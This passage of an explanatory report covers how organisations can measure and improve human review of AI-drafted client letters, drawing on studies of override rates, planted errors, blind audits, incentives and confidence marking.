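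The target could also have hidden the algorithm's mistakes. If payment stops on the predicted day, many stays will end around then, and the predictions will look accurate in the company's records whether or not the patients were ready to go home.

Patients' families have sued UnitedHealth, and their claims go beyond the documents about the target. They allege that the algorithm was blatantly inaccurate and that more than 90% of denials based on it were reversed on appeal. Few patients appeal, and those with strong cases are probably more likely to. If patients appealed 200 of 10,000 denials and won 180, that would show that 180 denials were wrong but leave 9,800 untested. A separate suit against Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, makes the same allegation about the 1% target but cites STAT's reporting, so it isn't independent evidence.

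Some evidence supports limiting overrides. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm they overrode, and hiring managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. A cap could improve decisions if reviewers gave up their worst overrides. But it doesn't help them recognise which those are, and the naviHealth employees reportedly came under pressure over patients they believed still needed care.

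A cap on overrides also limits how many errors advisers can fix in client letters. If 8% of drafts are flawed and advisers may override only 2%, at least 6% of letters will go out with an error. An adviser who has used up the month's allowance by the 20th would have to break the rule to correct a wrong surrender charge on the 21st.

### Six changes in a thousand

Staff almost never overrode Poland's system for profiling unemployed people, even though it had no published cap on overrides. From 2014, job centres used a scoring tool to divide people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. The tool combined eight facts already on file with answers to 16 questions, which a counsellor entered during an interview. The counsellor could then accept or change the proposed group.

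According to a 2015 ministry letter cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, counsellors changed 0.58% of the profiles. Later estimates were below 4%. Nearly half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed at least one profile, so many knew that they could.

Changing a profile took more effort than accepting it. The counsellor had to write a justification, and the software displayed a reminder that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* attributes the low rate of changes mainly to lack of time, but also to fear of trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor, and interviews that December averaged 5.2 minutes. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that research on over-reliance has focused on people's mental limitations and neglected workplace conditions like these.

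Many job centres were dissatisfied with the tool despite the low rate. In a government evaluation, 44% said that profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Poland's state auditor found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The government decided to abolish it by December 2019, after the constitutional court ruled that parliament should have specified in law which data the system used.

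Counsellors could also affect the result without overriding it, through their choice of which answers to enter, so the low override rate didn't mean that the computer determined every result. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so one counsellor recorded "too much competition" when the person's main problem was having no address. If somebody said that their willingness to commute for three hours a day would depend on the pay, the counsellor decided whether to count them as "ready" to do it.

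An adviser could do much the same with a drafting system. If he sees the wrong charge, tells the system to use 6% and approves the new draft unchanged, a log that compares only the final draft with the sent letter will show no override. The firm will then count him among the people who change nothing, even though he caught the error.

It is also unclear how many of the Polish profiles were wrong. The ministry had tuned the formula to put fixed shares of people in each group, so there is no obvious standard for judging whether one person's profile was a mistake. The 0.58% override rate was a good reason to investigate how counsellors worked, but it could not show what share of errors they caught.

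### What regulators want in the log

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, said in a 2019 blog post that reviewers shouldn't "routinely" apply a system's recommendation and that their involvement must be more than a token gesture. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarises the ICO's advice that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. Decisions by such reviewers may legally count as solely automated.

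An adviser who approves 99% of drafts could still pass that test by showing that he opened the surrender schedule each time, while one who approves 90% might fail it if he changed only the greetings.

*Human review*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, tells organisations to log each override and the reasons for it, and to give reviewers manageable caseloads. The toolkit calls for target accuracy rates when organisations test their systems but, like FINRA's report, sets no target for overrides.

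The Polish system followed the advice about logging by recording every change with a reason, but that seems to have put counsellors off making changes. The extra typing in Beck's experiment had a similar effect. The ICO's 2019 advice covers part of the problem, because it also calls for reviewers to have authority to override and confidence that nobody will penalise them for it. A firm could also ask for a short reason for a random sample of approvals, so that approving a letter isn't always easier than changing it.

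A single override rate for a whole process can hide parts of it that nobody reviews. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 findings on recruitment, describes a manager who sees candidates' scores in red, amber or green. She was trained to review all of them, but she concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button, because she gave the candidates no meaningful consideration. Suppose she rejects 10 of 20 green candidates, and 80 red candidates at a glance. Her 10% override rate looks healthy, but 80% of the candidates had no real review.

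Advisers might similarly read letters about withdrawals closely and approve those about changes of address with little checking. That could be sensible if change-of-address letters rarely contain harmful errors, and a separate override rate for each kind of letter would at least make the choice visible.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) takes a similar view to the ICO's, but these legal tests will rarely apply to the annuity letter. According to the ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the UK provisions cover decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. A letter telling a client what a withdrawal would cost usually just gives information, though one rejecting her insurance claim could convey such a decision.

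### When a low rate is worth investigating

The best argument for tracking the override rate is that it takes little work. The software already stores the draft and the sent letter, so a firm can calculate the rate every week for every team without interrupting anyone. An audit takes skilled people away from other work, so a firm may be able to run one only a few times a year.

The override rate is much more informative when combined with even an occasional audit. Suppose auditors check drafts before any adviser has seen them and find that 8% contain an error that matters. Over the same period, advisers override 1% of drafts. By the limit given earlier, d can't exceed O/q, or 12.5%, so the firm can conclude, without rechecking any approved letters, that at least 70 of the 80 flawed drafts in every 1,000 went to clients with an error.

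The conclusion holds up fairly well even if the audit is small. If the 8% came from 16 flawed drafts in a random sample of 200, the true share could plausibly be from 5% to 13%. The highest possible detection rate would then be between about 8% and 20%, and any figure in that range should worry the firm. But the calculation works only if the log includes every correction. It would fail if the firm counted rejected drafts but not edits, or if advisers often corrected errors by asking the system for a new draft.

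If auditors find errors in only 0.5% of a firm's drafts, an override rate of 1% is not in itself a cause for concern. A single threshold for every firm, or for every kind of letter within a firm, would therefore raise false alarms and miss cases where review was failing.

Individual advisers' rates are also too erratic to judge month by month. An adviser who reviews 100 drafts a month and overrides 2% of them in the long run has about a 13% chance of overriding none in a given month. In an office of 40 such advisers, about five would have a rate of zero in any month by chance. Six months of drafts would be a fairer test, because the chance of a zero would fall to about one in 180,000.

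A threshold meant to flag low override rates can also become a minimum to meet. If advisers learn that a rate below 1% brings a visit from the compliance officer, they can stay above it by rewording a sentence now and then. Keeping the threshold secret would help for a while, but advisers who get a visit will probably tell their colleagues why.

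## How can an organisation test whether its review catches errors?

A firm can test its advisers' reviews by planting errors in drafts, having experts recheck letters that have already gone out, or having two people review the same drafts separately and comparing what they find. A firm learns more from any of these methods than from its override rate, but all three tend to make review look better than it is.

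### Planting known errors

Suppose the brokerage plants 40 errors over three months. For each one, a quality team alters a correct draft, for example by changing a 6% surrender charge to 5%. The draft then enters an adviser's queue like any other. After the adviser approves, edits or rejects it, the team checks whether the error is gone. An edit that leaves the 5% in place counts as a miss. If advisers remove 26 of the 40 errors, the detection rate is 65%, with a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 78%. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side would take about 350 planted errors.

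The team also needs to watch what advisers do with sound drafts, because an adviser who rejects half of all drafts will remove about half of the planted errors without noticing any of them. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found this pattern in AI models that review chip designs. One weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, marked 74% of the faulty designs as faulty but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. It also rejected 41% of the correct designs.

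*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gave AI reviewers four versions of each scientific paper, one clean and three with planted errors. It used four types of error at three levels of severity, and spread the 12 combinations across the three altered copies so that no copy had unusually many errors. A brokerage could test its own reviewers the same way, with wrong figures, missing warnings, invented clauses and unsuitable advice as the four types. With 40 planted errors, it would have only three or four of each combination, so it could compare types or severities but not individual combinations.

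An organisation can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors the drafts contained. Harlan Mills proposed this method for software in 1972, according to *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997). If advisers corrected 52 real errors in the same three months, and they catch real errors at the same 65% rate as planted ones, the drafts contained about 80 real errors and 28 went out. The estimate is too low if real errors are harder to find than planted ones, and one early critic of the method argued that they usually are.

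### Fake guns in airport X-rays

Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted threats for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described new American baggage scanners that would randomly display fake images of items such as guns and record how security staff responded. In the version now common, the software projects a recorded X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the fake image.

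Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Fake threats appeared in 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fake ones. But screeners who did better on the fakes also did better in the covert tests. A score from planted errors can therefore overstate how many real errors reviewers catch and still show whether one group is better than another, or whether review is improving.

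Comparing individuals takes a lot of data. At first, about 100 fake images per screener were enough for a rough comparison. By the end of the four years, when nearly everyone scored well, the same comparison took 189. A score reliable enough to justify consequences for one person could take 350 to 730 images. If an adviser reviews 100 drafts a month and one in every 50 contains a planted error, reaching 100 planted errors would take more than four years. A brokerage should therefore pool its results instead of scoring each adviser.

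Some of the fake threats inserted into X-ray baggage images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images, and 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene. In some, the threat seemed to pass through a solid object such as the heel of a shoe. A later experiment, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), found that badly aligned threats were easier to spot but that this made little difference overall. Without the badly aligned threats, the airport's miss rate would have risen from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%.

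The rest of a letter can also reveal a planted error. If the quality team changes a 6% charge to 5% but leaves the total at $1,200, the adviser may notice the wrong arithmetic without checking the charge. In Lijo's experiment, AI reviewers caught 89% of the wrong figures copied from another company, which left the same number in the brief twice, but only 44–67% of the other kinds of error.

### Why seeding can overstate detection

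Even a carefully planted error may be easier to find than a real one. Mahmud tested twelve AI reviewers on the same 42 chip designs, using both faults that AI systems had made and faults that researchers had planted. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real faults but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a planted fault changes one visible symbol, while a real one sits in code that an AI wrote to look right throughout. The difference may not be the same size for people reading letters, but the explanation plausibly applies, since a model that gets the surrender charge wrong may write the next two paragraphs to fit it.

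The best errors to plant are real ones from the firm's own drafts, with the client's details changed. They should include errors found after an adviser had approved the letter. These make a harder and fairer test than the errors advisers corrected, which they already know how to catch.

Seeding also makes errors more common, which tends to make people better at finding them. If 2% of 1,000 drafts are flawed, planting 40 errors in one month triples the share to about 6%. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes a study of breast cancer screening that largely avoided this by slipping 50 known cancers and 50 healthy scans into a clinic's work over nine months. This raised the share of scans with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. The radiologists' detection rate under those conditions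 was 70%, but a test session with the same scans, half of them showing cancer, would have put it at 88%. A brokerage should therefore spread planted errors thinly through ordinary work rather than hold a test day.

Hiding test cases from reviewers is hard but possible. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe how a Houston laboratory tests its analysts with made-up cases. A separate quality division invents names, addresses and driving licence numbers, then submits the evidence through the police property room. From 2015 to 2018, analysts completed 901 such cases and recognised only 51 as tests. An adviser who knows his clients would spot an invented one more easily, so the method works best for a shared inbox. The firm can tell advisers that it plants errors without telling them where, as airports do with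 their screeners.

### Keeping a planted error from the client

In 2010 Slovak border police hid explosives in a traveller's luggage at Poprad airport to test their sniffer dogs. According to The Irish Times' *Slovakian comedy of errors*, a dog found them, but its handler removed only one batch before leaving for another job and forgot to return for the second. RTÉ's *Slovakian police apologise over explosives* reports that the traveller, an electrician who knew nothing about the test, carried the remaining explosives to his flat in Dublin.

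A firm that plants errors should have its mail system block them automatically, rather than rely on one person's memory to stop them. Each altered draft needs a hidden tag, and the server should block any message that has one. If the server can't check for tags, it should send nothing. Once the adviser has decided, the software should tell him about the planted error, restore the original draft and ask him to review it from the beginning, because it may also contain a real mistake.

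The adviser could still copy the altered text into his own email or quote the 5% to the client by phone. Comparing outgoing emails with the altered text reduces the first risk, and telling him about the alteration immediately reduces the second. For errors that could do serious harm, the safest choice is a letter to an invented client whose address leads to an internal mailbox.

### Rechecking letters that have gone out

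Planted errors show only how advisers handle the mistakes that the quality team thought of. A blind audit of sent letters can find mistakes of any kind. The firm draws letters at random, removes the adviser's name and the editing history, and asks experts to check every figure and recommendation against the client's file. Removing the name prevents the experts from being lenient with a colleague they respect.

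If every letter in the sample is clean, the firm can set an upper limit on its escape rate. Suppose that 1% of all letters contained an error. The chance of drawing n clean ones in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 299. About 300 clean letters therefore allow the firm to say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% go out flawed. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is 3 divided by the rate:

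| Escape rate the firm wants to rule out | Letters needed, all clean |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One flawed letter in the sample raises the number of letters needed to support the 1% claim from 299 to 473, and two raise it to 628. Even a good firm will often fail on its first try, since a firm with a true escape rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of drawing 299 clean letters. Reporting an estimate with its margin of error is usually more informative. For example, 6 flawed letters in a sample of 300 give an estimated escape rate of 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

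The calculation also assumes that the letters are independent. Lijo found no errors in 140 AI-drafted briefs, which would put the error rate below 2.1%, but he calls that reading generous because the briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings. Three hundred letters built on the same template would have a similar weakness.

Auditors miss errors too. If they notice only 80% of the flawed letters they read, the firm needs about 370 clean letters instead of 299. Even careful auditors can't discover facts that aren't in the file, such as the husband's illness. Auditors also have to agree on how strict to be, because strictness greatly changed the results when Fox and colleagues audited AI-written clinical notes.

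To measure the detection rate, auditors have to check the AI's original drafts as well as the sent letters. An escape rate of 2% could mean that 2% of drafts were flawed and advisers caught none of them, or that 20% were flawed and advisers caught nine in ten.

### Two reviewers and the errors they share

Two people can also estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose Anna and Ben check the same batch of drafts independently. Anna finds 20 errors and Ben finds 15, including 10 that Anna also found. Ben found half of the errors Anna found, so if he finds about half of all errors, there are about 30 in total. Together they found 25, so they both missed about 5. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

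With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) works through Chapman's version of the formula, which is designed for small samples. For Anna and Ben, this version gives 29.5 errors, with a 95% interval from about 23 to 36, though the true total can't be below the 25 they found.

The method assumes that an error Anna misses is no harder for Ben to find than any other, and a fluent draft can easily make that false. Suppose the batch contains 50 errors, and 20 of them are in passages so smooth that neither reviewer suspects anything. Anna and Ben find the same errors as before among the other 30. The formula still estimates a total of 30, but Anna and Ben have missed 25 errors instead of 5.

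The estimate is too low even when reviewers catch some of the hard errors. If a batch has 50 easy errors that each reviewer catches 80% of the time, and 50 hard ones that each catches 10% of the time, each will find about 45 errors. About 32 of these will be the same, so the formula will give a total of roughly 62 instead of 100. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) explains that researchers in public health and demography know this problem well, because two lists of people often miss the same ones.

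Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on software specifications with known defects, which NASA professionals had inspected. The estimates were usually too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. A firm with two reviewers should therefore treat the result as a minimum. The method may be most useful for checking the auditors, since a high estimate of the errors both missed would be a clear warning about the audit.

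Different reviewers are likely to miss the same omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best one caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. All seven of the errors they missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Human reviewers may have different weaknesses, but two advisers could just as easily overlook the same missing tax warning.

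### Review time, agreement and complaints

A firm can easily collect other signals, but they are much harder to interpret. Review time is informative mainly when it is very short. An adviser who approves a four-paragraph letter in five seconds can't have checked it against the surrender schedule, but taking five minutes doesn't show that the adviser checked it, because they may have been on the phone.

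Agreement between reviewers is reassuring only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four language models search 15,600 company filings for numerical limits that lenders had imposed. About 5% of the filings in which all four models found no limit did contain one. Every miss in the sample Gun examined came from something the models shared, such as the passages selected for them or the instructions they followed. Similarly, two advisers could agree that a client should switch annuities and both be wrong because the file they read has no record of a phone call in January.

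Complaints come only from clients who notice something wrong. Suppose 30 flawed letters go out each month and one client in 15 complains, so the firm receives two complaints. If the number of flawed letters rises by half, to 45, the firm should expect three complaints, which a manager could hardly distinguish from an ordinary month. Complaints are still worth reading individually, because each may reveal a kind of error that the quality team hadn't thought to plant.

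### A plan for 1,000 drafts a month

A firm of this size could combine planted errors with a blind audit:

1. Define three levels of severity. A wrong meeting date might be minor, a wrong surrender charge serious, and an unsuitable recommendation to switch annuities severe. Two auditors should mark the same 30 old letters and settle their disagreements before the count begins.
2. Each month, draw 100 drafts at random and keep both the AI's text and the letter as sent. The auditors check both versions without knowing who approved the letter. Where the adviser changed nothing, one check covers both. At ten minutes each, about 120 checks would take 20 hours.
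3. Plant 13 or 14 errors a month in other drafts, or 40 a quarter. That is less than 1.5% of all drafts.
4. Have a second auditor independently recheck 30 of the 100 drafts, to estimate how much the auditors miss.
5. Report the results every quarter for the firm as a whole.

After one quarter, the results might look like this:

| Severity | Flawed drafts, of 300 audited | Corrected before sending | Letters sent with an error | Planted errors caught |
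|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 8 | 5 | 3 | 9 of 10 |
| Serious | 6 | 4 | 3, including one an adviser introduced | 13 of 20 |
| Severe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 of 10 |
| All | 15 | 9 | 7 | 26 of 40 |

The draft error rate, q, is 15 in 300, or 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 8%. If advisers changed the substance of 14 of the 285 sound drafts, the false override rate, f, is also about 5%. Seven of the 300 letters, or 2.3%, went out with an error, which suggests that about 70 of the quarter's 3,000 letters did. The 95% interval for that estimate is roughly 1% to 5%, or about 30 to 140 letters.

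There are two estimates of the detection rate, d. Advisers corrected 9 of the 15 real errors (60%) and 26 of the 40 planted ones (65%). These rates aren't directly comparable, because the planted errors were more severe on average and advisers caught a smaller share of severe errors. If the planted errors had had the same mix of severities as the real ones, advisers would have caught about 77% of them. The gap between 77% and 60% could mean that the planted errors were too easy to catch, although 15 real errors are too few to be sure. After a year of audits, the firm would have about 60 real errors and could better judge how far to trust the estimate from planted ones.

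A random audit is least reliable for measuring severe errors, which matter most. If an audit of 300 letters finds one severe error, the quarter's total could plausibly be between one and about 55. If only 50 letters a month recommend switching annuities, the auditors should check all of them and report the results separately.

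## What helps reviewers catch more errors, and when does review make drafts worse?

A firm that finds its advisers missing a third of planted errors can change how they review, what the drafting system gives them, or which drafts they see. Researchers have tested most of these remedies, but nearly always on puzzles, images or diagnoses instead of client letters. Several remedies changed how often people accepted an AI's output without making them more accurate. There is also good evidence that people can make an AI's good work worse, so some argue that firms should send certain drafts unreviewed.

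### Answering before reading the draft

An adviser can avoid anchoring on a draft by forming his own view before opening it. He reads the client's question and her file, then notes the surrender charge, the warnings she needs and what he would recommend. This should help most with omissions, because a missing tax warning is much easier to notice if "tax before 59½" is on his list. Three lines of notes take far less time than a full reply, so the firm keeps most of the time the draft saves.

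Researchers call such steps "cognitive forcing functions", because they make people stop and think before judging. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". It cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be wrong than when they only saw its explanation. But people often found the most effective versions the most frustrating, and a frustrated adviser may soon fill in the list without thinking.

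The evidence for having people answer before they see the AI's recommendation is positive but modest. In Swaroop's puzzles, people without a timer accepted 36% of flawed recommendations when they answered first and 41% when the recommendation came with the question. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors saw the AI's view either before or after forming their own. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, so doctors don't seem to need to answer first to benefit from AI. However, answering first is mainly meant to protect people from bad advice, and average scores are a weak test of that if most of the advice is good.

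Beck's participants flagged fewer errors when they had to type in each correction, because disagreeing had become more work than agreeing. A firm could instead make approval take more effort than correction, by letting an adviser correct a charge with one click and asking him to select the relevant row of the schedule before he approves it. This design relies on the same effect of effort, but no one appears to have tested it on letters.

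### Training and warnings

Telling people that AI makes mistakes has not worked well. Flawed advice seems to have misled the doctors in Pakistan even after 20 hours of training. Puppart and Aru found that a short lesson on AI did not reduce over-reliance. Skitka's training helped students resist wrong instructions but did not help them notice unannounced events.

A general warning applies equally to every draft, so an adviser who reads "AI can make mistakes" forty times a day learns nothing about which letter to check, or which line of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a more specific remedy, which is to help people form accurate expectations of how a system performs.

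In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the cue that raised doctors' scores combined the AI's baseline accuracy with a signal about the particular case. Because the doctors got both together, we can't tell from the trial which part worked. The signal about the case seems more likely to have helped, because people can know an error rate and still miss many errors, as Epping's students did.

### Paying people to check

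Money can change behaviour dramatically without improving results. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, asked 180 people to identify distorted images with help from an AI that showed how confident it was. For each image, a participant could accept the AI's answer or choose to solve it independently. There were three pay schemes with the same maximum:

| Pay for each image | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Correct overall | Correct where people usually beat the AI |
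|---|---|---|---|
| 6p if correct | 51% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| 3p if correct, plus 3p for solving it independently | 13% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| 3p if correct, plus 6p for solving it independently, but only when the AI's confidence was low | 20% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

The flat bonus in the second row almost eliminated open reliance on the AI, partly because people learned to disguise it. They often chose to "solve" an image, collected the bonus and gave the AI's answer anyway. The rate was 38%, compared with 17% under ordinary pay. The third scheme seems to have worked better because it paid for effort only where a person was likely to add something.

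Holstein and colleagues report that the overall differences in accuracy are statistically significant, but gaps of about one percentage point between groups of 60 people could easily be due to chance. The gain on images where people usually beat the AI is more convincing. The equivalent for a firm would be paying advisers for careful work on difficult letters instead of rewarding every override.

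Incentives for careful review become more expensive as drafts improve. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's work on this problem. Suppose a proper check costs an adviser $2 worth of effort, and the firm pays a bonus for each letter that goes out correct. If 10% of drafts are flawed, checking raises his chance of the bonus by at most ten percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $20 to make checking worthwhile. The minimum rises to $100 if 2% are flawed and $400 if 0.5% are. The firm pays this bonus on nearly every letter, including those that were correct before review.

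Planting errors in drafts could reduce what the firm pays advisers for checking, though this scheme is untested. If the firm plants 13 errors in 1,000 drafts and pays about $154 for each one removed, checking is worth an average of $2 a draft to an adviser, even if he expects no real errors. He can't tell which drafts are altered, so he has to check them all. The firm would pay at most about $2,000. It would also have to penalise needless changes, or advisers could collect the money by rejecting every draft.

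Accountability can help people catch errors even without a bonus, depending on what they are accountable for. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Almog's participants expected him to look at how often they followed the AI, and they became less accurate. A manager who wants careful review should therefore ask advisers about errors in the letters they sent, not about their override rates.

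### A reason to agree or something to check

The drafting system can make errors easier or harder to find. Explanations from the AI, for example, often make people more willing to agree with it whether or not it is right.

The clearest field evidence comes from *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard-led experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 early-stage innovations to keep. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendations, especially when rejecting an idea. Both AI groups made better decisions than the people working alone. Adding the rationale made people follow the AI more often but did not lead to better decisions than the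 recommendation alone, and it may have led them to reject more unusual ideas with high potential.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found much the same in a simpler task. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a set amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy hardly differed between the groups. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. In an exploratory breakdown, explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones.

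Links to sources have helped reviewers more than explanations have. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect answers, while clickable sources made people more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept incorrect ones. This is probably because a source makes an answer easier to check. If the 5% in the annuity letter links to the right row of the surrender schedule, the adviser can find the mistake in seconds.

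The distinction isn't absolute, because some explanations can be checked. "The charge is 5% because the contract has passed its June anniversary" gives the adviser a claim he can check against the calendar. "The charge reflects the contract's standard terms" sounds reassuring but gives him nothing specific to check. Welzel and Vincent also cite Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding that explanations reduce over-reliance only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile.

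A link can also create false confidence, because a reviewer may trust the draft more after seeing the link, even without clicking it. A language model may invent a reference or cite a real clause that doesn't support the sentence. The software should therefore build each link from the document it retrieved and make the link open at the relevant passage.

### Marking what is uncertain

A drafting system can also show the reviewer where its draft is least reliable. In the annuity case, a note above the draft might say that the charge depends on the withdrawal date, that the system assumed a date after June, and that it had no record of phone calls. The adviser would then know to look up the charge and might remember the call in January.

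Statements of doubt in AI answers reduce over-reliance, but their wording matters. In a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions using an AI search tool. They agreed with the tool less often and were more accurate when it began uncertain answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

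Marks showing the AI's confidence don't need to be very precise. In a fact-checking experiment by economists at MIT and Wharton, people judged 72.5% of statements correctly when they saw the AI's confidence as one of three levels, and 72.3% when they saw an exact probability. In letters, a simple "check this" beside a figure may work as well as "73% confident".

Marking likely errors can make unmarked text look safe. Suppose 100 drafts each contain one error and advisers catch 33 of the errors without marks. With marks, they catch 80% of the marked errors but only 20% of the rest. If the system marks 60 of the errors, advisers catch 56. If it marks only 15, they catch 29, fewer than without marks. These rates are invented, but students in Skitka's study showed the pattern when they missed many events that their aid failed to announce. A firm can use its audits to check whether marked claims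 are wrong more often than unmarked ones.

Marking everything would also fail, because advisers would probably learn to dismiss the marks, as doctors in Seoul dismissed most of their medication alerts.

### When the system declines to draft

The system could also leave the whole reply to the adviser instead of marking a weak draft. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to an AI that sometimes withholds advice. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions, some with an AI that always gave advice and others with one that gave it selectively. The selective AI withheld advice at random, so the advice it did give was no better than the other AI's.

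People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the selective AI's advice, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own judgement. People who felt less knowledgeable tended to accept less. Greater acceptance was good here because all the advice was appropriate, but it could be harmful with flawed drafts. An adviser who believes the system offers a draft only when its confidence is high may check those drafts less carefully, and this experiment can't show whether that happens.

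When the system declines to draft a letter, the benefit for that letter is more certain. Without a draft that puts the charge at 5%, the adviser has to look it up.

Shorter drafts might help in a similar way. Every claim in a letter takes time to check, and the Indian eye surgeons deleted unneeded detail more often than they made any other kind of edit. In Welzel and Vincent's experiment with 47 people, those who saw a complete AI answer wrote text more like the AI's than those who got only key points and a suggested structure. The two groups had different writing tasks, so the format may not explain the difference. No published trial appears to have varied the length of a draft and counted the errors people caught. A firm that tries shorter drafts should make sure the system doesn't cut the warnings.

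### Software checks and second readers

Software is well suited to catching errors that people find tedious to check for. A program can compare the 5% with the schedule, confirm that clause 7.3 exists, and block any letter to a client under 59½ that discusses an annuity withdrawal without mentioning the tax. The last check can catch an omission only because somebody knew about the tax and wrote a rule for it.

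Language models can check less rigid criteria, such as whether a reply answers the question. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model rated answers to questions from surgery patients, and its ratings were close to physicians' overall. The paper suggests using such models to decide which cases people should see first. It also warns that when one AI system evaluates another, their errors can be correlated. This is likely if both read the same incomplete file. Omissions are another weak point, as Fox and colleagues found with clinical notes.

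A second human reviewer should help substantially if the two people miss different errors. If each independently catches a third of the errors, together they catch 56%, because only 44% get past both. If they miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing. Either reviewer must be able to stop a letter, because requiring both to agree before stopping it would catch fewer errors than one reviewer alone.

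Limited evidence suggests that adding a second reviewer may not catch more errors. In Skitka's second experiment, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events their automated aid didn't announce and to follow its wrong instructions, possibly because each person counted on the other. Office reviewers could do the same, particularly if the second one sees that a colleague has already approved the letter. Having them work separately would avoid that but double the cost, so most firms could afford it only for the riskiest letters.

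### Letting the AI decide the easy cases

If review takes time and reviewers add little to most cases, a firm can send them only the doubtful ones. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports the most thorough test of this idea, from the same fact-checking experiment that compared ways of showing confidence. In the second stage, 2,000 people who could search the web each judged 40 statements true or false. GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024, estimated the probability that each statement was true without web access.

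| Who decides | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, people without AI for the rest | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people who see its estimate for the rest | 74.9% |

The best arrangement let the AI decide whenever its estimate of the chance that a statement was true fell below 33% or above 69%, and sent the rest to a person. People could beat the AI on the statements between those thresholds, but on the others they trusted their own information too much and would have done better by following the AI. In one condition, they saw an average estimate of 81% for the statements the AI rated as likely to be true, and judged about 78% of those statements correctly.

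In this experiment, people helped mostly by replacing the AI on hard cases. Showing them the AI's estimate on those cases added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

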